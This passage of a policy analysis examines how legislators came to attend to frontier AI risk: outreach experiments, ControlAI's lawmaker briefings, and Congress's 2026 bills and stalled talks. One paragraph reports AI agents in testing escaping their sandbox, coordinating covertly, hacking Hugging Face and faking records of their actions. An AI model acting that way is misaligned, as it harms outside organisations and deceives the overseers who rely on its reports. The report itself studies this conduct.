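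Each email contained a story, expert information or, for the control group, background on the think tank. Each also framed AI as an issue of either technological competition or ethics, making six combinations. The researchers recorded who clicked on links to further material, and who registered for a webinar and attended it. They had preregistered their plan, which makes it harder to search for a favorable result afterwards.

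Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control email, and a story raised it by 34%. These are relative increases, so if 10 in every 100 offices had engaged with the control email, about 13 would have engaged with either alternative. Schiff and Schiff conclude only that stories work as well as expert information. Offices were equally interested in the ethical and the competitive framing.

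Clicks and webinar attendance show that someone in the office spent time on the subject, so they are good measures of attention but poor measures of understanding. A staffer might click, skim two paragraphs and close the page, or click because the email annoyed him. An office that doesn't click may know little about AI, may not care about it, or may already employ someone who follows it and have no use for an introductory webinar.

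Experiments on other subjects give more reason for caution. In four randomized trials, researchers emailed fact sheets on matters such as COVID-19 and police violence to state legislators, state staffers and federal staffers. According to Penn State's *Advancing the relevance of research to policymakers during times of crisis*, the changes that most often raised engagement included putting the legislator's name or district in the subject line, even though a name adds no information about the issue.

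The introduction to *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers' own article for a London School of Economics blog, calls stories "just as persuasive" as expert information and suggests that they help legislators "get up to speed quickly". These claims go further than the experiment, which recorded whether offices engaged, not whether legislators were then persuaded or learned anything.

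Engagement with both the stories and the expert information was greater in more professional legislatures, meaning roughly those with full-time members, proper salaries and staff. Congress is more professional than any state legislature, which suggests a bigger effect there. But engagement was also greater in states with less experience of AI policy, and by 2026 Congress had held hearings on AI for years, which suggests a smaller effect.

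A House member can employ up to 18 permanent staff, while some state legislators have no aide of their own, so an email to Congress has to get past more people. It also competes with far more lobbying. More importantly, the study's emails framed AI in terms of ethics and competition. Schiff and Schiff did not test whether an office would click on a warning that people could lose control of a model, and in 2021 many recipients might have taken such a warning for a prank.

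### Briefing lawmakers one at a time

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence, has delivered that warning in person. Its best-documented effort is in the UK, where its staff brief parliamentarians and then ask them to sign a statement. The statement says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company chiefs have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, and that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". Signatories ask for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems.

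Leticia García Martínez, who leads this work, described roughly its first six months in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025). She had met more than 70 parliamentarians, and one in three signed. About 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with AI, and most of those had only tried a chatbot for simple tasks. Few of their staff knew much more. MPs typically have three to five staffers, many of whom spend their time on constituents' problems, and those who wanted to learn about AI often said they had no time.

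By February 2026, ControlAI had given 140 introductory briefings and had more than 100 supporters, according to *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2026). A parliamentarian attended all but 14 of the briefings in person. *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026) puts the success rate at about one in two. An outside assessment, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach* (lgonza, 2026), puts it at 48.5% and counts 125 signatories from the Commons, the Lords and the devolved legislatures by 5 May 2026. It was written by members of a community that collaborates with ControlAI, and it discloses this conflict of interest. Fortune (2026) also reported more than 125 supporters in July.

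It is unclear from ControlAI's accounts how many of these people others had already briefed. García Martínez counts first meetings with her own organisation. Andrea writes that ControlAI "often" meets lawmakers who had never heard of the risks of superintelligence, but gives no figure.

The 48.5% figure excludes lawmakers who already supported the campaign and those who signed without a meeting. lgonza reports a little over 160 meetings. Even if each had introduced one new lawmaker to the subject, a rate of 48.5% would yield about 80 of the 125 signatures. The other 45 or so must have come another way, unless many meetings included several lawmakers.

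Selection is a larger problem. Andrea says the campaign began with cold outreach to all UK lawmakers, who number about 1,400 going by lgonza's estimate that the signatories make up 8.9% of the total. About one in ten had therefore taken a first briefing by February 2026. Lawmakers who agreed to spend 45 minutes discussing AI with a stranger were probably more open to the subject than those who ignored the email.

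There was no control group either, and much else changed over those months. García Martínez names two outside influences, the spread of sexualised deepfakes and the visible pace of AI development. She also says that recruiting became easier after the first 40 or 50 supporters, because they introduced colleagues and made signing look safer. The numbers fit her account. There were about 23 signatures after the first 70 briefings (one in three) and 70 after 140 (one in two), so the second 70 briefings would have produced about 47, a rate of two in three. Some of those probably came from people briefed earlier. But if people signed only because of the information they were given, it shouldn't matter so much who else had signed.

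ControlAI also has an interest in the result, since it uses these figures to raise money. lgonza's assessment ends by recommending that donors give more. The signatures are still real. García Martínez points out that parliamentarians are polite and rarely call a meeting a waste of time, so she prefers to judge by what they do, and a public signature is much better evidence than a compliment. When she first showed staffers and MPs the statement, they told her nobody would sign anything with the word "extinction" in it.

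Still, signing doesn't require believing in that risk. The sentence about extinction only reports what other people have said, so a lawmaker who thinks they are wrong could sign in good conscience. The campaign has led to some actions that take more commitment than signing, including two debates in the House of Lords. Eleven MPs also co-sponsored an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of AI systems or data centres in an emergency.

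The American figures are less detailed. lgonza reports that the equivalent of 1.2 full-time staff met 18 members of Congress (3.4% of the total), and staff at more than 90 congressional offices, in about nine months. ControlAI claims over 100 briefings since mid-2025 but doesn't separate those for members from those for staff. Its page on the US work doesn't give the number who took a public position afterwards.

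The UK success rate is a poor guide to what the Washington meetings achieved. Nine in ten British briefings reached the lawmaker, but most in Washington reached only staff, who can't sign for their boss. The Washington briefings also argue for a global prohibition, whereas British parliamentarians are asked to sign a call for regulation.

### Unexposed or unpersuaded

The three designs complement each other badly, because each is weak on a different population.

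| Design | People studied | Comparison group | What it can show about inattention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys (Punchbowl News, Hatz and colleagues) | Senior congressional staff; local officials | None | Whether officials feel informed, but not whether information would change their minds |
| Randomized emails (Schiff and Schiff) | State legislative offices in 2021 | Offices that received the control email | Whether a better message gets more offices to look, but not what they conclude |
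| Briefings (ControlAI) | UK lawmakers who agreed to meet | None | Which objections survive a full hearing, but not how common they are among lawmakers who stayed away |

There is fairly good evidence that many officials lacked exposure to the subject, at least until early 2025. García Martínez quotes an American advocate who writes as Mass_Driver. In December 2024 he met with at least five congressional offices, some of them on the Judiciary Committee, and the people he met were very surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws don't cover AI developers. Two months later he met a representative who didn't know that language models are hard to interpret. These are anecdotes from a man arguing for more advocacy, but they concern whether people knew specific facts.

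*The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026) makes the same case about policymakers worldwide. Its author, who runs a think tank that briefs policymakers, estimates that most of the 100 to 1,000 most influential ones have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He thinks this is the main reason they aren't worried, though he concedes that some have had that conversation and dismissed the risk.

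The post predicts that a single half-hour meeting with a minister's chief of staff would change almost nothing. It cites research on canvassing in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, a very small shift. That is hard to reconcile with ControlAI's one-in-two signing rate unless many of the people who signed were already sympathetic or signed without changing their minds much, both of which seem likely.

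About half of the lawmakers who took a meeting did not sign, even after a briefing from people whose job is to persuade them. One told García Martínez that a company's board would stop it from building anything unacceptably dangerous. A staffer said ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes", and that the recipes weren't very good. Other lawmakers suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investors, or said that governments that couldn't get suicide videos off the internet had no hope of managing AI.

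Few of these replies express considered disagreement. The remark about recipes comes from someone who has seen only weak uses of the technology, and seeing stronger ones might change his mind. The point about executives is a real argument, and García Martínez calls it fair. A better example of considered disagreement is the position of Representative Jay Obernolte, who had followed AI for years when he called licences for frontier models the wrong path.

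Another parliamentarian stopped García Martínez halfway through to ask what he could do about it, since he could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". He was neither ignorant nor opposed. Someone in his position lacks a next step, and another briefing on the risk would not provide one.

On this evidence, lack of exposure explains a good part of the inattention before 2026, but nobody can say whether it explains a third or most of it. There has been no randomized trial of briefings on frontier risks in congressional offices.

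Political scientists already have a model for such an experiment. Adam Zelizer worked for a caucus in a Southern state legislature and briefed about 75 legislators on real bills, as he explains in the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*. He prepared briefings on 16 bills and drew four at random for each legislator. That gave him about 300 pairings of a legislator with a bill she was briefed on and 900 with a bill she wasn't, so he could compare each legislator with herself across bills. Zelizer (2018), in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information*, notes that theories of lobbying and committees assume that information changes lawmakers' positions, but that there is little direct evidence for this. The Niskanen Center presented his findings as an optimistic account of lawmakers.

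A version for Congress could randomly assign each office briefings on, say, cyberattacks, engineered pathogens, loss of control and chip exports. Researchers would test what the staff knew before and after, ask how worried they were, and then track for a year which offices asked questions at hearings, sponsored bills or assigned someone to the subject. In *SciComm Optimizer for Policy Engagement*, Scott, Collier and colleagues used this kind of outcome to judge a research outreach programme, looking at how state legislators used research in public.

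If staff learned the facts and grew more worried, the problem was lack of exposure. If they learned the facts and stayed calm, they disagree that the facts are cause for worry. If they grew worried but their offices still did nothing, the offices had competing priorities or nothing useful to do.

Much of the infrastructure for surveying officials about AI already exists. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass 2025* (2025) drew on five surveys of senior Hill staff in a single year, and pollsters could add factual questions about AI to such surveys. Legislators sometimes answer surveys too. For Appraise Network's *MP survey 2023* (2023), YouGov asked British MPs how informed they felt about AI's implications.

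The small size of Congress would limit what a trial could detect. With 200 briefed offices and 200 unbriefed ones, a trial would probably detect a rise from 8% to 18% in the share signing a letter like the one of May 2026, but would probably miss a rise to 11%. Offices also talk to each other, so the briefings would affect some of the unbriefed offices too. The many briefings in September 2026 have probably made the trial harder, since fewer offices now count as unexposed.

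## How attention rose in 2026, and what Congress did with it

In December 2025, House Speaker Mike Johnson declined to reconvene the House's bipartisan task force on AI, so Democrats formed their own panel, according to MS NOW's *Progressive critics raise flags about House Democrats’ AI panel’s conflicts*. In September 2026, dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action on frontier AI within three days of one researcher's resignation. By that weekend, the heads of three AI companies had called for a slowdown. Several bills were already pending, but by early December 2026 Congress had not enacted a law on frontier capability risks.

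### April to August: a restricted model and a break-in

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and gave it only to selected customers, because it was so good at hacking. That month a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI and American power. AP reported that many members there openly worried about the model. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, answered, "I don't think it's going to kill us," though he wanted the government to fund safety research seriously.

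Other members asked about pornographic deepfakes, AI's energy use, and federal workers who put sensitive data into chatbots. Eric Burlison, whom the January census had listed as taking AGI seriously, compared one company's automated factories to Star Trek and asked how congressional districts could attract AI firms. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith that Congress would adopt sensible guardrails.

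Thirty-five House members wrote their letter about Mythos in May. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed his order on frontier models, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, toured Capitol Hill to promote his company's plan for federal oversight. When a reporter asked Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, whether Congress could pass something in 2026, she replied, "It's June." Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* found that many Democrats preferred to wait until after the election, when they might have more control over the result. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

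On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. As a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight committees, so they split it into smaller bills. The House Science Committee approved eleven of these in July, but none had reached the floor by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which had not yet had a hearing.

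In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and code. Two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Some agents had also faked records of their own actions. The reviewers found successful fakes in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*, but described the faking as small-scale. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their agents had also left test environments and hacked other organisations.

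The kind of accident that specialists had warned about had now happened at three companies. Yet until the second week of September, many lawmakers still thought of AI mainly as a source of public anger about data centers, lawmakers and aides told Sanger and Volz for *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers*.

### One resignation and a week of proposals

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic after four months. He had previously worked at OpenAI, and he gave up his equity when he left. He wrote that AI's own builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. Several Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him, including Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on keeping AI's behaviour in line with human goals. Hubinger put the risk of mass extinction over the next decade above 10%.

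Members responded even though Congress was in recess. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, asked for a special session on AI. Ro Khanna wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear power and aviation. Bernie Sanders invited colleagues to a private briefing, and Josh Hawley told Altman that his subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face attack. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, Solender (2026) counted dozens of members calling for urgent action, most of them Democrats.

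Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on 12 September urging companies to slow down, and Altman and Elon Musk agreed within hours. When Congress returned on 14 September, the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, demanded a classified briefing on frontier models for all senators (The Straits Times, *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*). House Democrats met privately about AI on 15 September, and Sanders scheduled his briefing for 16 September. Yassamin Ansari, a House Democrat, circulated a letter asking Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, 2026, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*).

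Coxon's post may have drawn more attention from Congress than years of reports had. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser quoted in Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, said it was the first time most politicians had "actually heard from a researcher". That can't fully explain the attention, because more than 1,300 computer scientists had called for a slowdown shortly before Coxon resigned. But Coxon had given up money to speak, his colleagues confirmed what he said, and he put it in one sentence anyone could understand.

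The timing suggests he made a difference, because the review of the Hugging Face attack had been public for 13 days without prompting anything similar. But the attack probably explains much of why members took him seriously. When ten House members from both parties wrote to their leaders on 15 September, they based their case on the companies' disclosures. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails*, they pointed out that OpenAI had been unaware of the Hugging Face attack for about a week.

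Some of the activity had also started before Coxon's post. Ted Lieu and Bill Foster had met the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, the week before it to discuss a select committee on AI. By then an election was eight weeks away, and anger about data centers had already made AI a campaign issue. Coxon's post seems to have determined when Congress reacted, while the incidents supplied most of the reasons. This has happened only once, so nobody can say how Congress would have reacted to the same post in January.

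Not everyone was persuaded. The top Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, called the warnings a coordinated media operation. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, called the threat "scary stuff" on television but shared posts about whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI. Coxon said leaving was his own decision.

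Most of the leading proposals in September were older than the alarm:

| Proposal | What it would do | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Senate talks (Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar) | Let the commerce secretary demand proof that developers take reasonable precautions | Built on a bill that Thune and Klobuchar got through committee in the previous Congress |
| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte, Trahan) | Require published risk plans, incident reports and outside reviews; override some state laws | June draft, introduced on 23 July |
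| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Make companies keep the ability to shut a system down, and let the Homeland Security Department order it | Introduced on 23 July |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Set up an Energy Department programme to test advanced AI, including for loss of control | Introduced before the September alarm |
| Sanders–Casar proposal | Pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence | Promised in the days after Coxon's post |
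| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | Require a National Security Agency review before a model's release | Announced on 18 September, introduced on 10 November |

### The Senate bill, week by week

The Senate bill had the most powerful sponsors. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was working on it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce it the following week. A day later, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that the senators disagreed about how far the bill should go.

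By 14 September there were doubts outside the Senate too. OpenAI was the company most in favour of the talks. Anthropic, Democrats and AI safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself, according to *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026).

No text of the bill was public, but an aide and a lobbyist described its main ideas to Reuters (*US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, 2026). The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care"), and could send government auditors to test their products. Negotiators were also considering a way for the government to block the release of an unsafe model, which the company could challenge in federal court. The same part of the bill would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some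 AI risks. Most of the bill's force would depend on what counted as "reasonable", which Reuters could not find out.

On 15 September, Thune said he would see whether the bill "gets any traction". John Barrasso, his deputy, said he did not see a solution getting to a vote. Several Senate Republicans told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation in depth at their policy lunch that day (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026).

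The next day, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the window before the election was "essentially shut". John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was planning to ask the Senate to pass a narrow bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch that companies controlled. Kennedy thought a broader AI bill would be impossible before the election and probably after it.

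On 29 September, Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that the talks had stalled and that their committee would not act before the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Cruz blamed the lack of bipartisan agreement and said any committee vote would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress in January.

### Why the talks failed

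The calendar is probably the weakest explanation, though it is the easiest. When the House returned, it had only four working days left before the election, and Johnson cancelled votes so that its recess began a day early. But in June, when Congress still had weeks of legislative time, Cantwell had already said it was too late. Congress also had more time after the election. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December, yet on 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) still found no clear consensus on the core ideas for a law.

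The bill text was missing mostly because the negotiators disagreed about what it should require. Cantwell, who was not part of the talks, opposed a light-touch approach and opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. House members disagreed on the same question. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu would reject any bill that stopped states from going further than the federal rules, which puts him at odds with the FRONTIER Act as introduced.

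Democrats also had reason to hold out, since they expected to gain seats. In September many were already describing AI as a job for 2027.

Trump's opposition made a compromise less attractive to both parties. On 14 September he called the issue a "hoax" and said existing law already gave the government enough power over AI companies. Thune and Cruz kept negotiating, but they would have had to defy their own president, and Democrats would have had to accept weaker rules, for a bill he would probably not sign. Michael Garcia, who left the government's cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials feared "getting ahead of the president" and that technology executives sometimes phoned Trump to kill a policy.

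Congress can move faster than it has on AI. AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026) cites the financial crisis of 2008 and the pandemic of 2020, when Republican presidents worked with Democrats in Congress to pass huge measures. Divided government didn't prevent a deal in either case, but both presidents wanted a bill. In September, Cruz had nothing he could bring to a vote because the two sides disagreed over substance, and Trump's position gave them little reason to compromise.

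AI executives instead agreed to a voluntary accord with Trump. Johnson had announced on 15 September that he and Trump were "summoning" them to the White House. Altman, Amodei, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang signed the accord two weeks later, on the day that Semafor reported the standstill. The accord relies mainly on auditors and leaves open the possibility of regulation later. Some Republicans saw self-regulation as a first stage. Thom Tillis, a retiring senator from North Carolina who rejected Trump's "hoax" label, wanted the industry to work out rules that Congress could then partly write into law.

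### Data centers and the November election

On 3 November, Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An NBC News exit poll seemed to show that AI had played a large part. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in the poll called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* describes the question as covering both AI and data centers, and reports that 65% of Democrats and 39% of Republicans gave one of those two answers.

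The poll can't show how many people voted out of fear of frontier models, because a voter worried about her electricity bill would have given the same answer as one worried about human extinction. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue.

A survey of 1,000 adults in August comes closer to separating the two concerns, because respondents explained their views in their own words. Sixty-five per cent opposed a data center in their community. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), the researchers' article in The Conversation, reports that 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity or water. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its makers, and worry about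 loss of control or weapons can be only part of that. The survey preceded Coxon's post, so the share may have risen by November.

The two concerns overlap. CBS found that a majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and that those voters opposed local data centers. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast, though some may have meant too fast for workers to find new jobs.

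Congress found it easier to act on data centers. In September, Johnson was resisting any broad regulation of AI but preparing a House vote on a narrow data center bill. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill on federal permits that includes protections for electricity customers near data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Higher electricity bills are a familiar harm, and senators could give the job of protecting customers to a federal energy regulator.

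Voters' anger about data centers may still lead to rules on frontier models, because it gives members an electoral reason to be seen regulating AI companies. It could also use up the time Congress has for AI, since a member can satisfy angry constituents with a bill about water and power.

### A caucus, and an argument over a committee

On 19 November, George Whitesides, a California Democrat, launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with Don Beyer and Nathaniel Moran, who were both on the January list. *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (Office of Rep. George Whitesides, 2026) presents it as the first of its kind. The caucus began with 26 members, about 6% of the House. Seven were Republicans, despite the White House's opposition to regulation (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*). The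 members plan to promote bills and, after an AI incident, to bring together developers, independent experts and officials to brief Congress. But a caucus is a voluntary group and cannot issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor.

A select committee, which the House sets up for one subject, could have subpoena power and its own staff. Most of Solender's sources in September thought the idea had wide support. The sceptical Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong liked it too, because it would be "a waste" for that member's staff to study AI in depth when a new panel could do the work.

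By November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Both reactions make sense, since the leaders of a busy committee would like someone else to do the studying but want to keep the power to write the bills. The National Law Review's *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) predicts that House leaders will settle the matter in the rules package the House adopts in January. Senators had not decided on a new committee either.

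House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-highest post on 18 November. Cantwell, who was not part of the September talks, is likely to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats' Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). As chair, she would decide which AI bills the committee considers. Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, and Obernolte had not signed on to the changes by the end of November.

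Even with their new majorities, Democrats would need about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Trump wrote after the election that he was "100% in favor of Super Intelligence".

### How the three accounts of attention did

Downs's issue-attention cycle describes September well. A small group had worried for years, a dramatic series of events alarmed everyone else, and confident solutions followed. Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender that the national debt was complicated and would take decades, but that regulating AI was "so straightforward". His confidence is close to the euphoria Downs expected in the second stage.

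His later stages had not clearly arrived by December. Members were still introducing bills, and a new group called Irreplaceable had just begun a seven-figure campaign for a halt to frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Three months is too short to test whether boredom sets in as he predicted. One early hint of a shift was that the prominent hearing on 3 December was about Nvidia, its chief executive and chip sales to China.

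Kingdon's account of policy windows fit what happened to the bill better. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, used Kingdon's metaphor on 9 September when he wrote, "The AI policy window is open, for now." Members mostly took up existing proposals, and Congress had enacted nothing when the pre-election window closed.

The AI Kill Switch Act also shows that an event can make a ready-made proposal popular even when the proposal fits the event poorly. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. According to Broadband Breakfast, the bill covers systems that a company offers to others and incidents outside structured testing. The attack began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released, so it might not have counted as an incident under the bill.

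Under Kingdon's theory, a small community of specialists should have had only a few proposals ready, but Congress had more bills than it could agree on. Politics, the third stream in his theory, was missing. The election has changed that stream in Congress but not in the White House.

Jones and Baumgartner would expect lawmakers to ignore most signals and then seize on one, which is roughly how they treated the 1,300 scientists, the August review and Coxon. Attention clearly jumped, but it did not bring the sudden change in policy that is the most distinctive prediction of their account. Throughout September, Trump and Johnson still treated AI as a race with China. Johnson controlled whether a bill could reach the House floor, and Trump controlled whether it would be signed. If Jones and Baumgartner are right, the old view survived because the people who held it could also block change, and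 a major policy change would have to wait until they lost that power or changed their minds.

### Whether late attention is a fault

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, complained to AP in September that "we never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." But Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, has argued that democratic government is meant to react. There is a good case for this, because legislators who act before a harm appears have to guess what it will look like and ask voters to accept real burdens to avoid something that may never happen. After an accident, they know more and have broader consent.

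Johnson argued against haste, telling CNN on 13 September that the United States would lose the AI race to China if Congress "just races in" with an emergency session. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* quotes him as saying that Congress was "less qualified" to write the rules than the people building the technology.

The Kill Switch Act gives some support to his case for caution, since even members who know the subject well wrote a bill that might not cover the accident everyone was talking about. His remedy is harder to defend, because if Congress knows too little to write rules, it could hire people who know more. He had also declined to revive the task force that might have helped.

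The main reply is that this risk may not allow a second try. Reacting works when a country can survive its first serious failure and learn from it, as the United States did after the 2008 financial crisis. If people permanently lost control of an AI system, no law passed afterward could restore it. Ben Buchanan, an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins, told Sanger and Volz that there are only two ways to respond to exponential development, "too early or too late", and that the world had missed its chance to be too early. The ten House members similarly warned in their letter that Congress "may not receive another warning shot".

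Much of this dispute depends on whether small accidents will come before large ones. If they do, Congress can wait and respond to the small ones. The Hugging Face attack suggests that at least some warnings are survivable, which supports Ball's side. But the next failure may not be as mild, and the attack ran for about a week before OpenAI noticed.

Ball's argument depends on the government reacting, so it also gives a standard for judging what Congress did after its warning in July 2026. By early December, Congress had held briefings, opened an investigation and formed a caucus. But whether the companies had to report the next break-in, or let outsiders check their tests, still depended largely on their own promises and on state laws.

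## How many people in Washington follow frontier AI

In mid-2026, before the September surge, an estimated 200 people in Washington followed frontier AI and its risks as their main work, with a plausible range of 135 to 335. Nobody has counted them directly. They have no licence or professional body, and many have job titles that don't mention AI. The best available method is to add up how many work at each agency, congressional office, think tank and company. Some of these numbers come from published figures and others are guesses.

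### A count of the whole field

The closest published count is global. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, published in September 2025, Stephen McAleese estimated that the equivalent of 500 people worked full-time on AI safety outside technical research, mostly on policy, governance and advocacy. Another 600 did technical research. For each organisation he could find, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn profiles and publications, then made what he calls an "intuitive guess" at how many of its people worked on the subject. His list for the non-technical side has 45 organisations and 489 people.

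McAleese's guesses look low for governments. He gave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, 10 people, when it probably has about 30. He gave the UK's AI Security Institute 75 across his two lists. Eight months later, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put it at roughly 100, though the institute may have grown in between. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions to the technical list kept raising the figures for earlier years, and suggested that the true current number might be 50% to 100% higher. Other entries are too high. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, in Cambridge, told McAleese that perhaps a quarter of its 25 people worked on the governance of very advanced AI.

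Few of the people on the list work in Washington. The largest entry is the European AI Office, with 50 people, and the next is a British research group with 40. The only entries clearly based in Washington are Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, with 20 people, and CAISI, which brings the total to 30. Five American policy and advocacy groups (the Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Center for AI Safety, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI Policy Institute) have another 28 people between them, some of whom work in Washington. The city therefore accounts for between 30 and 58 people, or 6% to 12% of the list.

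But the list leaves out many Washington organizations that publish on frontier AI, including RAND, the Center for a New American Security, the Institute for Progress and the Federation of American Scientists. It also leaves out the AI Policy Network and Anthropic's policy staff. Those two organizations each employed one of the two witnesses who discussed loss of control with the House China committee in June 2025.

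### How fast the field has grown

McAleese's reported growth rate of about 30% a year needs correcting before anyone uses it to update his count. He put the non-technical field at 100 people in 2022 and 500 three years later, which is growth of about 71% a year (the cube root of 5 is 1.71).

The difference comes from how he filled in the earlier years. When readers questioned the technical figures, he explained that his new model uses each organisation's 2025 staff count for every year since it opened, so the total rises only when a new organisation opens. Applying this rule to the non-technical list gives 294 people for 2022, nearly three times his original count, and growth of only 18% or 19% a year since then.

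His 30% seems to be the average annual growth since 2010. The list has 10 people in 2010, all of them at DeepMind, and 489 in 2025, which works out to growth of 30% a year. But DeepMind was only founded in 2010, and it's hard to believe that it had ten people working on AI governance that year.

In his 2022 post, McAleese assumed that an organisation starts with one person and adds staff at a steady pace. Applying that rule to his new list gives about 158 people in 2022 and growth of 46% a year. This is probably closer to the truth than either extreme, because the original 100 also left out organisations he has found since. At that rate, 500 people in September 2025 would have grown to about 730 by September 2026.

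### CAISI's money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the office's operating budget at about $15 million. The other $5 million or so comes from a one-time $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for updating agencies' technology. CAISI is spending the loan over two years.

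The size of its staff is harder to establish. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, which uses the office's new name, describes six teams as "small" without giving a total. Two indirect calculations agree fairly well:

- **From the British staff.** Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in the summer of 2026 that the UK institute had more than three times CAISI's staff. If the institute had 100 people, CAISI had at most 33.
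- **From the budget.** The Institute for Progress reckons that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including benefits and internal services. It adds 10% for other overheads, then 10% for contracts and 8% for computing, which multiplies the wage bill by about 1.3. At those rates, $15 million pays for 33 people. The $10 million appropriation alone would pay for 22.

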